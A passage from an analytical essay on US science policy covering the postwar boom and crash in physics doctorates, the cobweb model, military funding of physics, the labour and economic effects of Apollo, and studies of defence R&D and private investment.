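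The lesson about recruitment applies least well in peacetime. OSRD moved most of the country's leading physicists within months, but at the time the alternative for many young researchers was the army, their employers had agreed to lend them at cost, and almost everyone wanted the same outcome. A peacetime agency has to recruit people who can stay where they are or leave for a better offer, so it will have to spend more per researcher or move fewer of them.

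## Physics after the war: the growth in training and the crash around 1970

Physics had great prestige at the end of the war, but American universities awarded only about 43 doctorates in the field in 1945, because most of the likely candidates had gone to wartime laboratories or the armed forces. In 1971 they awarded 1,625, and by 1980 the number had dropped to 862. Public money paid for most of the growth, and much of the decline came after that money was cut.

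The MIT historian Kaiser (2012) reports in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* that the number of physics doctorates awarded each year took 13 years to double before the war. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, reaching about 500. Part of this growth came from students returning to finish degrees that the war had interrupted. The optical society Optica estimates that the number was still about 500 in 1960, and it then tripled in a decade.

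| Year | US physics doctorates |
|---|---|
| 1945 | about 43 |
| 1951 | about 500 |
| 1960 | about 500 |
| 1966 | 995 |
| 1967 | 1,248 |
| 1968 | 1,338 |
| 1969 | 1,349 |
| 1970 | 1,544 |
| 1971 | 1,625 |
| 1972 | 1,505 |
| 1973 | 1,458 |
| 1974 | 1,206 |
| 1975 | 1,169 |
| 1980 | 862 |

The figures from 1966 on come from the National Science Foundation's *Physics degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*. The National Academies' *Education and Supply of Physicists* uses a different count, which puts the peak a year earlier, at 1,545.

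Population growth explains little of the boom. Kaiser (2020) pointed out in an MIT lecture that people aged 25 to 29, the usual age for finishing a doctorate, were a shrinking share of the population while physics boomed and a growing share while it crashed. The only other country with such a boom was the Soviet Union, where physics also outgrew every other field. In the decade after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, British physics doctorates grew no faster than British doctorates in general, and Canadian ones grew more slowly.

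### Who paid for the students

The Office of Naval Research, which the Navy set up in 1946, supported university physics before any civilian science foundation existed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a nominally civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons complex, paid for most of the large particle accelerators. The National Science Foundation (NSF) joined them in 1950 but supplied only a small share of the money. Kaiser cites the historian Paul Forman's finding that the AEC and the military together provided 96 percent of the funding for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Total funding for basic physics had meanwhile grown 25-fold in about fifteen years.

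Much of this money reached students as wages for work on a professor's contract. Kaiser writes that the Defense Department's campus research funded the education of nearly all physics graduate students in these years. For about two decades the government also let science students defer military service, so a graduate place offered some of the protection that a job in a wartime laboratory had. Universities opened new programmes to take in the students, and the number of institutions awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

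In the 1950s, officials argued that the Soviet Union was training far more "scientific manpower" than the United States. Their main evidence came from Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, whose tables seemed to show the Soviet Union graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States. DeWitt warned, among other things, that many of the Soviet graduates had studied by post and never entered a laboratory. The ratio also held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, leaving out science and mathematics. In physics, the same tables showed the United States ahead by two to one. Newspapers, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission repeated the ratio without the warnings. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, used it in radio talks without knowing where it came from.

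After Sputnik, physicists and legislators used this supposed gap to pass the National Defense Education Act, which President Eisenhower signed in September 1958. It provided about $1 billion for fields that Congress considered important to defence, including science, mathematics, engineering and the study of foreign regions. In its first four years it paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year, when the country was producing 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Kaiser describes this as an overnight 70 percent increase in the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences. That is probably too high, because some of the fellowships could go to other subjects and not every fellow finishes a doctorate. Still, the Act subsidised the supply of scientists directly, roughly as Romer would later recommend, and the supply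 grew in response.

### The shortage of jobs

Demand for physicists weakened in the late 1960s. The Vietnam War squeezed federal research budgets, and Pentagon auditors began to doubt that basic research on campuses was worth its cost. Congress then passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose, and the NSF could not afford to fund everything the military dropped. The space programme was also hiring fewer people. The government ended draft deferments for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later.

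Until the mid-1960s, more employers than job-seekers registered with the placement service of the American Institute of Physics. At the American Physical Society's annual meeting in 1968, nearly 1,000 applicants competed for 253 jobs. At a meeting in 1970 there were 1,010 applicants for 63 jobs, and in 1971, 1,053 for 53.

These ratios overstate the shortage. Gruner explained in *Why There Is a Job Shortage* in June 1970 that when jobs look scarce, candidates apply everywhere and universities hold back offers to see what happens. If one university delays hiring an assistant professor, the postdoctoral researcher who wants that job stays in their current post, and a graduating student elsewhere cannot take it.

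Gruner, an NSF official, therefore made a separate estimate for 1968 to 1973. He expected universities to produce about 6,500 physics doctorates, while deaths and retirements among physicists with doctorates would open only about 650 posts because the profession was so young. Even if people with new doctorates filled every new college post and every vacancy left by any kind of physicist, there would be room for about 3,700 of them. The other 2,800 would need new jobs outside teaching, but industry and government had created at most 2,300 in the previous five years, when federal research budgets were growing quickly. The system had been training people largely to staff its own expansion. Allan Cartter, an economist of higher education, had warned in 1965 that the shortage of college teachers would end by the early 1970s, but few people acted on the warning.

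Most of the surplus physicists found other work. The MIT physicist Lee Grodzins traced them for the American Physical Society's *Conference on Tradition and Change in Physics Graduate Education* (1975). About as many people with doctorates worked in physics in 1973 as in 1968, roughly 17,000, although universities had awarded about as many physics doctorates since 1969 as in the previous nine years. More than 6,000 physicists were working in other fields, about 45 percent in engineering, 10 percent in the biosciences and 6 percent in computer science, while nearly 1,000 had left science altogether. Only about 300 of the country's 23,600 physics doctorates were unemployed. The cut in physics funding therefore redirected physicists a second time, now out of the field, and other employers gained people whose training the government had largely paid for. Basic research was the main activity of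 13 percent of those who left physics, compared with 28 percent of those who stayed.

Europhysics News (1971) reported that 14 percent of the physics graduates of 1970 left the United States, and that half of those who left were American citizens.

The crash hurt younger physicists most. Departments hired between 1,100 and 1,200 new faculty in the autumn of 1968 and about half as many five years later, mostly to replace people who had left. An assistant professor who was denied promotion at a doctorate-granting department had about a two in five chance of a faculty job elsewhere in the mid-1960s, but only a one in six chance by the early 1970s. The National Academies described a "missing generation" of young academics. People hired during the boom kept their tenured posts, and the median age of university physicists rose from 38 in 1973 to 44 in 1981.

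### The cobweb model

In *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market*, Freeman (1975) analysed physics with a cobweb model, named after the pattern it traces on a graph of pay against numbers. In this model, students choose a subject based on current salaries but graduate years later, so their numbers rise too far when pay is high and fall too far when it is low. Kuehn and Salzman found the same cycle in engineering.

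In a hypothetical cycle, universities start by producing 1,000 physics doctorates a year, and starting pay is at an index of 100. Students take six years to qualify, about the average gap between a bachelor's degree and a physics doctorate in *Supply and Demand for Mathematicians and Physicists* (Blank and Stigler, 1957). For each one-point rise in pay, employers immediately want to hire 10 fewer people a year, and universities produce 8 more doctorates a year six years later. The government then raises its research budget, so that employers would hire 1,500 people a year at the old pay.

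Only 1,000 are available, so pay rises until employers want no more than that:

1,500 − 10 × (pay − 100) = 1,000, so pay = 150.

New students see pay of 150, and six years later 1,400 of them graduate (1,000 + 8 × 50). Employers will hire all 1,400 only if pay falls to 110. The next students see pay of 110, so in year 12 only 1,080 graduate and pay rises to 142. Each swing is a fifth smaller than the last, and the market settles at about 1,220 doctorates a year and pay of 128. If students responded to pay more strongly than employers did, the swings would grow instead.

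The picture is much worse if the government returns its budget to the old level in year 6, just as the large class graduates.

| | Budget stays up: doctorates | Budget stays up: pay | Budget cut in year 6: doctorates | Budget cut in year 6: pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, after the rise | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Year 6 | 1,400 | 110 | 1,400 | 60 |
| Year 12 | 1,080 | 142 | 680 | 132 |
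| Year 18 | 1,336 | 116 | 1,256 | 74 |

If the budget stays steady, the students' mistake gradually reduces the rise in pay but never pushes pay below its starting level. Pay crashes only if the budget is also cut, which is closer to what happened in physics.

The student response in this example is close to Freeman's estimate, which Ehrenberg (1991), in *Decisions to Undertake and Complete Doctoral Study*, reports as an elasticity of 0.8 to 0.9 for both entrants and new doctorates. Ehrenberg considered all such estimates tentative because the studies used short runs of data and left out most of the things that might influence a student.

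Events in the 1970s fitted the model fairly well. Gruner had warned that students might overreact to the bad news and create a new shortage by the end of the decade. At the start of the decade, 25 percent of new physics doctorates had no job offer when they graduated. By 1980 only 2 percent had none, though academic posts were still scarce. The longer record fits less well, because a six-year lag should produce peaks about 12 years apart, but the next peak in physics doctorates after 1971 came in 1994, when there were 1,548. That boom followed the growth in defence spending under President Reagan, and the number fell again after the Cold War ended. Foreign students also filled some of the places that Americans left. More than 1,000 foreign students entered American graduate programmes in physics in 1983, compared with about 600 a year in the 1970s.

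Kaiser thinks a better comparison is a speculative bubble, in which exaggerated claims attract money and the money seems to confirm the claims. Economists' models have forecast the market for scientists poorly, and a 2000 National Research Council report cites a review that found flaws in virtually all of them. But the two explanations apply to different people. The misused Soviet figures help explain why Congress paid for so much training, while a student choosing physics in 1960 could see real fellowships and job offers. The cobweb model explains why such students kept graduating in record numbers after the jobs had gone.

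### Did military money change the subject itself?

Forman (1987), in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, argued that military funding had changed what physicists studied as well as how many of them there were. He thought the armed forces influenced physicists more than physicists influenced them, although physicists believed they were using military money for their own purposes. In his view, the discipline turned from understanding nature towards technique and devices.

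Forman's evidence included the funding shares and the history of quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. That history shows how a patron could shape a field without giving orders. When the Office of Naval Research came to believe that quantum techniques were transforming microwave technology, it asked the physicist Charles Townes to organise a 1959 conference on them. According to a 1988 account in Physics Today, the organisers put the phrase "Quantum Electronics" in the conference title, which placed the topic on the border between physics and engineering. Physicists at the time also acknowledged how much of their work was connected with defence. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote that national security had accounted for a high proportion of American physicists' working hours for fifteen years.

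The historian Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that physicists had kept their own aims and had helped to define what national security required of them. He also objected to the idea of distortion because it implies that an undistorted physics exists, when physics in every period depends on who pays for it. Particle physics supports his first point, since the AEC's accelerators gave physicists a rapid succession of new particles with no evident military use.

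The funding shares show who paid for physics, but they cannot settle whether military money distorted it. They don't show what the same physicists would have done with other money, and when 98 percent of funding comes from defence agencies, there is almost no one to compare them with. Kevles is right that nobody can observe physics without a patron. But Forman's main claim does not depend on the word "distortion", since a historian can still compare physics under a military patron with physics under a civilian one.

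Public money also affected the content of physics by increasing the number of people trained in it. The *Physical Review*, the main American journal, printed fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Influential members of the American Physical Society's council resisted dividing it for years because they feared splitting the discipline, but in 1970 it became four separate journals. By then, departments had stopped expecting doctoral students to know the whole of physics. Kaiser attributes much of this specialisation to the growth in enrolment, which would have had a similar effect whatever the military wanted from the research.

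Between 1971 and 1981, after the military cut back its support for basic research on campus, annual doctorates fell from 278 to 117 in particle physics and from 442 to 250 in solid-state physics, but rose from 25 to 54 in optics, one of the most applied branches. These figures don't show whether military money had been the main thing drawing physicists towards devices. If it had, the cutback should have weakened that draw, but by then industry was offering more of the jobs, and the armed forces were still paying for a good deal of laser research.

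A better test would follow individual research groups through the Mansfield Amendment and compare those that moved from military to NSF money with similar groups that kept their military contracts. If both kept working on the same problems, Kevles would be largely right about physicists' independence. If the NSF-funded groups moved away from work on devices, that would support Forman.

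## Apollo: who was drawn into the space programme and what it did for the economy

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy proposed that the United States land a person on the Moon and return them safely before the end of the decade. The job fell to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which had opened in October 1958 as part of the American response to Sputnik. NASA started with about 8,000 staff from an older aeronautics agency and soon took over the Army's rocket engineers under Wernher von Braun. Apollo mainly needed engineers, whereas the wartime laboratories had relied heavily on physicists. NASA got most of these engineers by paying companies to employ them.

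### How many people it employed

NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4 percent of federal spending. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, a study of the space programme's economic effects, point out that all federal research outside defence made up 1.5 percent in 2020. Some of NASA's money went to satellites, probes and aircraft. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, write that the Moon landing never accounted for more than 60 percent of the agency's effort.

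The old aeronautics agency had done most of its research in its own laboratories, but by the 1962 fiscal year NASA was spending 90 percent of its money on outside suppliers. Its first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, disliked adding to the government payroll and thought contracts would strengthen the aerospace industry. In 1965 ten companies received nearly 70 percent of the contract money. Members of Congress complained that most of the money went to a few states, and NASA replied that it chose contractors for their competence.

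| | 1960 | 1965 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's own staff | 10,200 | 34,300 | about 23,000 |
| Staff of contractors and universities | 30,500 | 376,700 | about 29,000 |
| Total | 40,700 | 411,000 | 52,224 |

The total grew tenfold in five years. Universities accounted for only 1.7 percent of it in 1965, or about 7,000 people.

NASA's share of the country's scientists and engineers is harder to estimate. In *Needs and Resources*, a chapter of its 1964 report on technical talent, a committee under James Killian of MIT estimated that the United States had about 950,000 engineers and 500,000 scientists, excluding school teachers, and that 20 to 30 percent of them worked on national security or space. The committee described the underlying study as good only for order-of-magnitude comparisons, and the percentage combines NASA with the Defense Department and the atomic programme. NASA's 411,000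 people also included machinists, technicians and clerks. If between a tenth and a third of the 411,000 were scientists or engineers, NASA had roughly 3 to 9 percent of the national total.

The government had much greater influence within research and development, where it paid for the work of about three-fifths of the scientists and engineers. The Defense Department and NASA distributed 80 percent of the federal money.

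### Where the engineers came from

Engineers were already scarce when Kennedy made his proposal. *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, a NASA-funded study by the economist Folk (1968), found that their pay had been rising faster than other workers' since about the time of the Korean War, which began in 1950. Aeronautical and electrical engineers were consistently hard to find, while chemical, civil, mining and industrial engineers were plentiful. Goolsbee later found much the same division in wage records. Apollo therefore worsened a shortage in specialties that defence contractors were already competing for.

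About 350,000 scientists and engineers worked in R&D in 1963. Folk concluded that most were either newly trained or had moved from engineering jobs outside research. Many employers who lost engineers to research hired people without degrees or redesigned the jobs. The practice of having new engineering graduates spend a year or two on elementary drafting largely disappeared. When engineers left drafting to design guidance systems, the country probably lost less than the number who moved would suggest.

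The demand for engineers also drew away teachers, a more serious loss because it weakened the schools and universities that would have to train more engineers. Most school districts paid all teachers on a single scale, so they could not offer more to a mathematics teacher who had an offer from industry. Folk wrote that unqualified and untrained teachers ended up teaching a substantial share of high school mathematics classes. Universities had a similar problem with engineering and physics professors, and filled some of the gaps with graduate students.

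The federal government also lost staff to its own contractors. The National Research Council's *Toward Better Utilization of Scientific and Engineering Talent* (1964), the Killian committee's full report, found that the highest career grade in the civil service paid $20,000, while similar work in business paid between $32,500 and $45,000. The government often reimbursed contractors for salaries that it could not legally pay its own scientists.

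Many people also had to move house. When NASA opened its Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, it could hire almost all its technical and clerical workers locally, but only a tenth of its 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators came from the area. Within five years more than 125 technology companies doing space work had opened offices there.

NASA's spending peaked in 1965 and had fallen by more than half by the mid-1970s. Staffing totals show how many space jobs disappeared, but not where the people who held them went to work next. The best record of individual careers from that period is Grodzins's survey of physicists, many of whom moved into engineering just as the space programme was cutting engineering jobs.

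### The argument in 1963

Kennedy had warned in 1961 that the programme would be expensive, and two years later Congress began to see how much it would cost. In March 1963 James Webb, who had succeeded Glennan, asked for $5.7 billion, an increase of 54 percent in one year. Nearly 80 percent of the increase was for human spaceflight. By then, estimates of Apollo's total cost ranged from $20 billion to $40 billion.

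Philip Abelson, a geophysicist who edited the journal *Science*, attacked the programme in an editorial on 19 April. He argued that unmanned probes could collect more and better data for about 1 percent of the cost, and that neither military advantages nor "technological fallout" justified sending people. The NASA history *Moonport* reports that Abelson later informally surveyed scientists and found an overwhelming number opposed to the project. A critic's informal survey is weak evidence of what scientists in general thought, but many other critics said the space programme was luring promising young people away from other worthwhile research and unbalancing American science.

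Warren Weaver, a vice-president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, tried to show what the country was giving up. For $30 billion, Weaver calculated, it could do all of the following:

- raise every teacher's pay by 10 percent for ten years
- give $10 million each to 200 small colleges
- pay for seven-year scholarships, at $4,000 a year, to produce 50,000 new scientists and engineers with doctorates
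- give $200 million each to ten new medical schools
- build and endow universities in 53 poor countries
- create three more Rockefeller Foundations

That would still leave $100 million for teaching the public about science. In 1973 NASA officially estimated Apollo's cost at $25.4 billion, so Weaver's figure was somewhat too high, although he had called it an underestimate.

The scholarships would have cost $1.4 billion, less than 5 percent of Weaver's total, so the country could have paid for both Apollo and many more doctorates. According to Time (1963), Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, made much the same point to businessmen, saying the real failure was that the country was not spending the money to train more people in other fields. Wiesner was right about the money, but this did not resolve the complaint about talent in 1963, because students who took up Weaver's scholarships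 that autumn would have finished in 1970, after the first Moon landing.

Businessmen told Time that government projects were taking their best researchers and pushing up the pay of those who stayed. The magazine put the country's R&D spending that year at $17 billion and estimated that barely $3 billion of it would go to purely commercial work. Kennedy had conceded in his economic report that year that civilian industry was going short of scientists and engineers. Herman Sheets, head of research at the Electric Boat division of General Dynamics, said that engineers were not interested in designing a new washing machine. The complaint was about the appeal of the work as well as the pay. General Dynamics was itself one of the four largest recipients of federal R&D money. Simon Ramo, whose company was also a large defence contractor, expected the research to benefit business eventually.

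NASA's main defence was that critics were judging Apollo by the wrong standard. Hugh Dryden, the deputy administrator, said nobody at the agency had ever claimed that the government chose the Moon landing for its science alone. The National Academy of Sciences had taken a similar view in a 1962 summer study, which held that Apollo had to be an engineering effort until success was in sight, with science to come later. James Webb, NASA's administrator, had also protected other research. In late 1962 he refused a request from the head of human spaceflight to move money into Apollo from the rest of NASA, including its science programme. The dispute reached the White House, where Kennedy accepted that the extra money could wait for the next budget.

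On 10 and 11 June 1963 ten scientists, starting with Abelson, testified before the Senate's space committee. The NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that they came closest to agreeing that the deadline probably encouraged waste and that many other national problems deserved equal attention, but that they did not agree that the attention to space was skewing American science. Time's account of the same week stressed the witnesses who thought that space and defence were diverting money and people from civilian products. The hearing produced no joint finding and no new data.

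Congress cut NASA's request by $612 million and passed the remaining $5.1 billion by large majorities. Supporters of Apollo often argued that cancelling it would not have freed its money for schools or cities, because each of those causes had to win votes on its own merits. This was probably true of the money but is less clearly true of the engineers, since they would have needed other jobs and some would have taken them in civilian industry. Many scientists feared that Apollo would consume the budget for space science, but that budget grew from $617.5 million to $664.9 million over the next two years, and no one can show that it would have grown faster without the Moon landing.

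### What the Killian committee found

In 1961 Kennedy asked the National Academy of Sciences to study how the country was using its technical workforce. Killian, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser when the government created NASA, led the resulting committee, whose members had ties to the space programme. President Johnson released their report in July 1964, and in *Letter to Dr. Killian in Response to Report* (1964) he promised to have his science adviser and the Secretary of Labor consider what the government should do next.

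As far as the committee could learn, nobody had adequately studied the demand for engineers before the decision to go to the Moon or the earlier decisions to build missiles. It said a useful study was probably impossible at the time, partly because the data did not exist. Its first recommendation was that, before starting a large programme, the government estimate how many scientists and engineers it would need and what other work would lose them. It wanted a unit in the President's executive office to coordinate the figures. NASA was ahead of the Defense Department in collecting this kind of information, because the law required it to gather data on its contractors' scientists and engineers.

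The committee largely sided with the government on the businessmen's main complaint. Research was advancing slowly in some civilian industries, but the committee did not think federal demand for engineers was a prime cause. In construction, for example, it blamed local building codes, labour practices and the small size of most firms. A builder with twenty employees would probably not have hired research engineers even without NASA. That reasoning is less convincing for makers of appliances or machine tools, which did employ engineers and had to match aerospace pay. The committee also wrote that there was little useful information on how scientists and engineers moved between jobs, so its conclusion rested more on judgement than on data.

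The committee also considered how contractors used their staff. Some kept more engineers than their current contracts required to be ready to bid for the next one, a practice known as stockpiling. Some prolonged contracts with unnecessary design changes. The National Research Council report warned against exaggerating these abuses, since spare engineers could usefully work on new ideas, and its two case studies found no positive evidence of them. But both studies were of successful projects, the Titan II missile and a naval computer system, where one would not expect the worst waste.

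The report also dealt with what should happen to engineers when the money stopped. The committee praised agencies for cancelling failing projects early, but pointed out that this saves talent only if the engineers can move immediately to other useful work. It recommended that government and industry plan these moves together, offer engineers further training at universities, and help groups of them start companies. These recommendations came five years before the aerospace cuts and the crash in physics jobs described in the previous section.

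### Using Soviet technology to find a comparison

Economists later tried to measure what Apollo did for industry. The main obstacle is that NASA, because it was in a hurry, gave contracts to firms that already had the right skills, and these firms might have grown anyway.

Kantor and Whalley defined space technology by what the Soviet Union was using, drawing on declassified assessments that the CIA wrote regularly during the Cold War. Soviet engineers had to solve the same physical problems as NASA but could not hire the best American firms, so their choices reflect the requirements of spaceflight more than the prospects of particular American companies.

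Kantor and Whalley scored American patents from before 1958 by how similar their scientific terms were to those in the CIA assessments. They then averaged the scores for each industry in each county. A pair such as electronics in Los Angeles County counted as having high space capability if its average was above the median. Finally, they used the federal census of manufacturing to follow output, employment and investment in these pairs from 1947 to 1992.

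They then made what economists call a triple-difference comparison. It begins with the change after 1958 in capable places minus the change in less capable ones, within the two industries that received nearly 90 percent of NASA's manufacturing contracts, transport equipment and electronics. It then subtracts the same difference for other industries. This removes the effect of anything that made places with many technical patents grow faster in every industry. In simplified form:

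ln(output) = *β*₁ × (capable × space industry × 1959–72) + *β*₂ × (capable × space industry × 1973–92) + controls + error

The controls include permanent differences between counties and between industries, national changes in each year, and the number of patents each pair had before 1958. *β*₁ measures the extra growth during the race to the Moon and *β*₂ the extra growth afterwards, both compared with the years before 1958. The 2023 draft gives these results, converted here from logarithms:

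| Extra growth in capable places | 1959–72 | 1973–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Value added (sales minus materials) | 42% | 46% |
| Employment | 52% | 43% |
| Capital | 36% | 75% |
| Productivity | −4% | −2% |

The productivity estimates are too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. The other estimates are large and statistically significant. The capable places showed no sign of faster growth before 1958, and NASA spent much more in them, as the method requires.

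One reason for caution is that the estimates depend on a fairly small group, since only 76 of the 735 county-industry pairs in the 1958 data were in a space industry. Another is that spaceflight and missiles required similar skills, and "missiles" was one of the most frequent technical terms in the CIA documents, so a place that scored highly may have grown because of Air Force orders. Kantor and Whalley tried to rule this out by controlling for military patents, local defence spending and the number of defence-funded scientists, and their results hardly changed. They acknowledge that patents undercount military research in this period, because the armed services usually let contractors keep the patents.

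The second column of results also does not show what happens when public money stops. NASA's total budget fell after the Moon landings, but the agency still spent about $88 million more in the capable places than elsewhere, compared with $80 million more during the race (both in 1958 dollars). The extra jobs may have lasted because NASA kept awarding extra contracts in those places.

### Which inventors moved

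If the favoured places grew by drawing people from elsewhere, the country as a whole gained less than those places did. To check whether this happened, Kantor and Whalley used patents from 1945 to 1992 to track individual inventors' moves between counties. For the more productive half of inventors, they compared the number who moved between each pair of counties with the number who stayed.

Inventors in the space industries moved towards places with higher space capability. If a destination's capability score was 10 percent higher relative to the inventor's home county, the odds of moving there rose by an extra 2.6 percent during the space race and 6.7 percent after it, compared with inventors in other industries and with the years before NASA. Differences in state taxes do not explain the pattern. The response may have been larger after the space race because people take time to move, though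 NASA was also still spending in these places.

This is some of the best evidence that Apollo changed where technical people worked, but it covers only people who patented, and it doesn't show who changed fields. Kantor and Whalley assigned each inventor to the one industry in which they had patented most often over their whole career. The data therefore show when an engineer moved from Ohio to Los Angeles to keep working on electronics, but not when an engineer already in Los Angeles switched from washing machines to spacecraft. Businessmen in 1963 were worried about that second kind of move.

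Kantor and Whalley also asked whether NASA spending in other places helped or harmed a county's own space industries. A county could gain by selling parts to the places that received the money, or lose workers to them. Using a model of trade between counties, they found that the overall effect was close to zero, and concluded that the national effect on the space industries was about the same as the local one.

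### The multiplier and the 77 percent return

To compare NASA's contracts with other public spending, Kantor and Whalley calculated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output that comes with each extra dollar of government spending. In the 2023 draft it was 1.6 during the space race and after it. They considered this normal because a survey of similar local estimates had produced a figure of 1.8. If the research had produced knowledge that made other firms more productive, they would have expected a higher multiplier that rose over time.

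The same draft reported a social return of 77 percent, which sounds unusually high. The two numbers are compatible because they summarise the same estimates in different ways. The multiplier compares extra output with spending in the same period. The rate of return treats the spending as an investment and is the interest rate at which the later benefits would just repay the early costs.

If the government spends $100 and output eventually rises by $160, the multiplier is 1.6 regardless of when the gain comes. The return is 60 percent if the whole gain comes after one year, but only about 10 percent a year if it comes after five. A programme with an average multiplier can therefore have a very high return if output rises soon after the spending or stays higher for some years.

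A high return of this kind does not mean that the research was especially fruitful. The draft calculates it from the increase in output, and the table above shows that output rose because companies used more workers and capital, with no measurable rise in productivity. Those workers and machines would have produced something elsewhere. A full account of the social return would subtract that lost production, but the draft does not mention doing so. It does find that space industries in other counties did not shrink on balance, but engineers can also come from universities, schools or industries that sold nothing to NASA, and Folk's evidence suggests that many did.

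The published article, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025) in the *American Economic Review*, is much less favourable to Apollo than the draft. The draft's abstract reported "meaningful economic effects", while the published abstract calls them "only modest". In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Whalley put the multiplier at about 0.3. A summary from Florida State University, where Kantor works, gives the same figure and compares it with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general.

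The growth estimates seem to have changed little, since Kantor still spoke of increases of 35 to 50 percent in the interview. Kantor and Whalley therefore probably changed how they converted the percentages to dollars. In the draft, they had scaled value added up to total sales, which include the materials and parts a firm buys from others. Sales in manufacturing are often about twice value added, so dropping that step could have halved the multiplier, but that alone would not have lowered it to 0.3.

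The 77 percent return does not appear in the published abstract, the highlights of the interview or the university's summary, and it is hard to reconcile with the new multiplier. If $100 of spending raised output by $30 once, the extra output would be worth less than the spending. Even if output stayed $30 higher permanently, the annual return would be only 30 percent. The 77 percent figure is best cited as a result from the draft.

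A multiplier below one suggests that companies working for NASA did less work for other customers or passed part of their orders to suppliers elsewhere. Otherwise, when NASA bought $100 of work from a local company, local output should have risen by about $100. Both probably happened to some extent. Doing less work for other customers would be crowding out, which fits what businessmen were saying in 1963, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

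### The case for more moonshots

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known advocate of programmes modelled on Apollo. Kantor and Whalley cite her 2021 book *Mission Economy* for the view that space research had unusually high returns because NASA was very good at coordinating research and because competition with the Soviet Union motivated scientists to work exceptionally hard.

Kantor and Whalley found no rise in productivity at any point before 1992, either in the places that did the work or in nearby industries. This counts against the broader economic version of the claim, that good coordination and hard work made American industry better at producing things. In the interview, Kantor attributed the lack of a rise to Apollo mostly combining existing ideas and speeding up their development. A 1972 study of NASA's contributions to technology had similarly described the agency's role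 as mostly incremental.

The results are weaker evidence about whether NASA was well run. An agency that coordinates its contractors well gets to the Moon sooner or for less money, but that benefit goes to the government as the customer and need not appear in an electronics firm's accounts. The productivity measure also uses the value of what firms sold, so it cannot separate quantity from quality and price. Under a contract that pays costs plus a fixed fee, a company that finds a cheaper way to build a valve receives less money for it, and its measured productivity may not rise. Some real improvement among NASA's contractors could therefore have gone unrecorded.

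The study also leaves out NASA's spending at universities and in its own research centres, which Kantor and Whalley think may have been more basic and a better source of new knowledge. It covers only manufacturing, so it would miss gains in weather forecasting or telecommunications from satellites, and it does not count benefits abroad. The draft lists integrated circuits, digital communications and computer simulation among the technologies that the space race advanced. Much of their value would have reached firms far from the contractor, where a comparison between counties is least likely to detect it. But filling these gaps would not support the claim that contracts with industry, which received most of the money, made nearby manufacturers more productive.

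Studies of public research as a whole are more favourable. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) cites the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who estimate a return of 140 to 210 percent on federal research outside defence and find that it raises private productivity. Ciaffi, Deleidi and a co-author (2026) find that civil and military research have similar effects on the economy and that both support long-term growth. Because these studies look at whole economies, they can include benefits far beyond one county. They also average over many kinds of research, so a high overall return is consistent with a low one for Apollo's engineering contracts.

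Kantor thinks the difference depends on what the government buys. Research that adds to basic knowledge can help many firms, while a programme to build one machine mainly helps the firms that build it. Whalley suggested judging a mission by how much the country values completing it. By that standard, the case for Apollo depends on how much the country valued landing on the Moon before the Soviet Union. A new moonshot for cancer or energy would have to justify its cost through better treatments or cheaper power.

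## Defence research contracts and private investment

Economists have more evidence from defence than from any other field on whether public research money displaces private money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) puts American defence R&D at $78 billion in 2016, or 57 percent of all government research spending. Defence budgets also rise and fall with wars, treaties and elections, which usually have little to do with whether an industry is ready for new ideas.

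The older studies had mixed results. In a review by David and colleagues, published in 2000, about a third of the studies found that public money replaced private money. This finding was much more common in studies of firms than in studies of whole industries or countries. Industry totals include the research that rivals and suppliers do in response to a contract, which a comparison between firms leaves out. But they can also rise simply because a technology has become promising.

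The economist Frank Lichtenberg, who studied American defence contractors in the 1980s, argued that firms spend their own money on research to win production orders. The Pentagon often chooses between competing designs, and the winner can expect years of orders. A company's private research may therefore rise alongside its public contracts because the company is pursuing those orders. A study that looks only at research contracts will wrongly attribute the effect of government purchases to the research contracts.

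### Using defence budgets to isolate the effect

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025), the published version of the 2019 study, is the most thorough attempt to get around these problems. They found that when government-funded research in an industry or firm rises by 10 percent, privately funded research there rises by 5 to 6 percent.

The evidence comes from two datasets. One covers 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. The other, from a French government survey, follows 12,539 firms between 1980 and 2015. In both, "private" research means research that companies pay for themselves, so a public contract can't automatically raise the amount of private research recorded.

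Governments may favour industries that are thriving or try to rescue ones that are struggling, and either habit would distort a simple comparison. Moretti and colleagues therefore predicted how much defence research money each industry would get, using a formula that ignores how the industry is doing in that country:

predicted defence R&D = industry's share of American defence R&D × country's total defence R&D

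Suppose aerospace gets 40 percent of American defence research money and textiles get 1 percent. If Spain raises its defence research budget by €100 million, the formula predicts an extra €40 million for Spanish aerospace and €1 million for Spanish textiles, however Spain actually divides the money. Moretti and colleagues used this prediction as an instrumental variable, meaning they used only the part of public funding that moves with it. For French firms, they used French industry shares and left out each firm's own subsidies.

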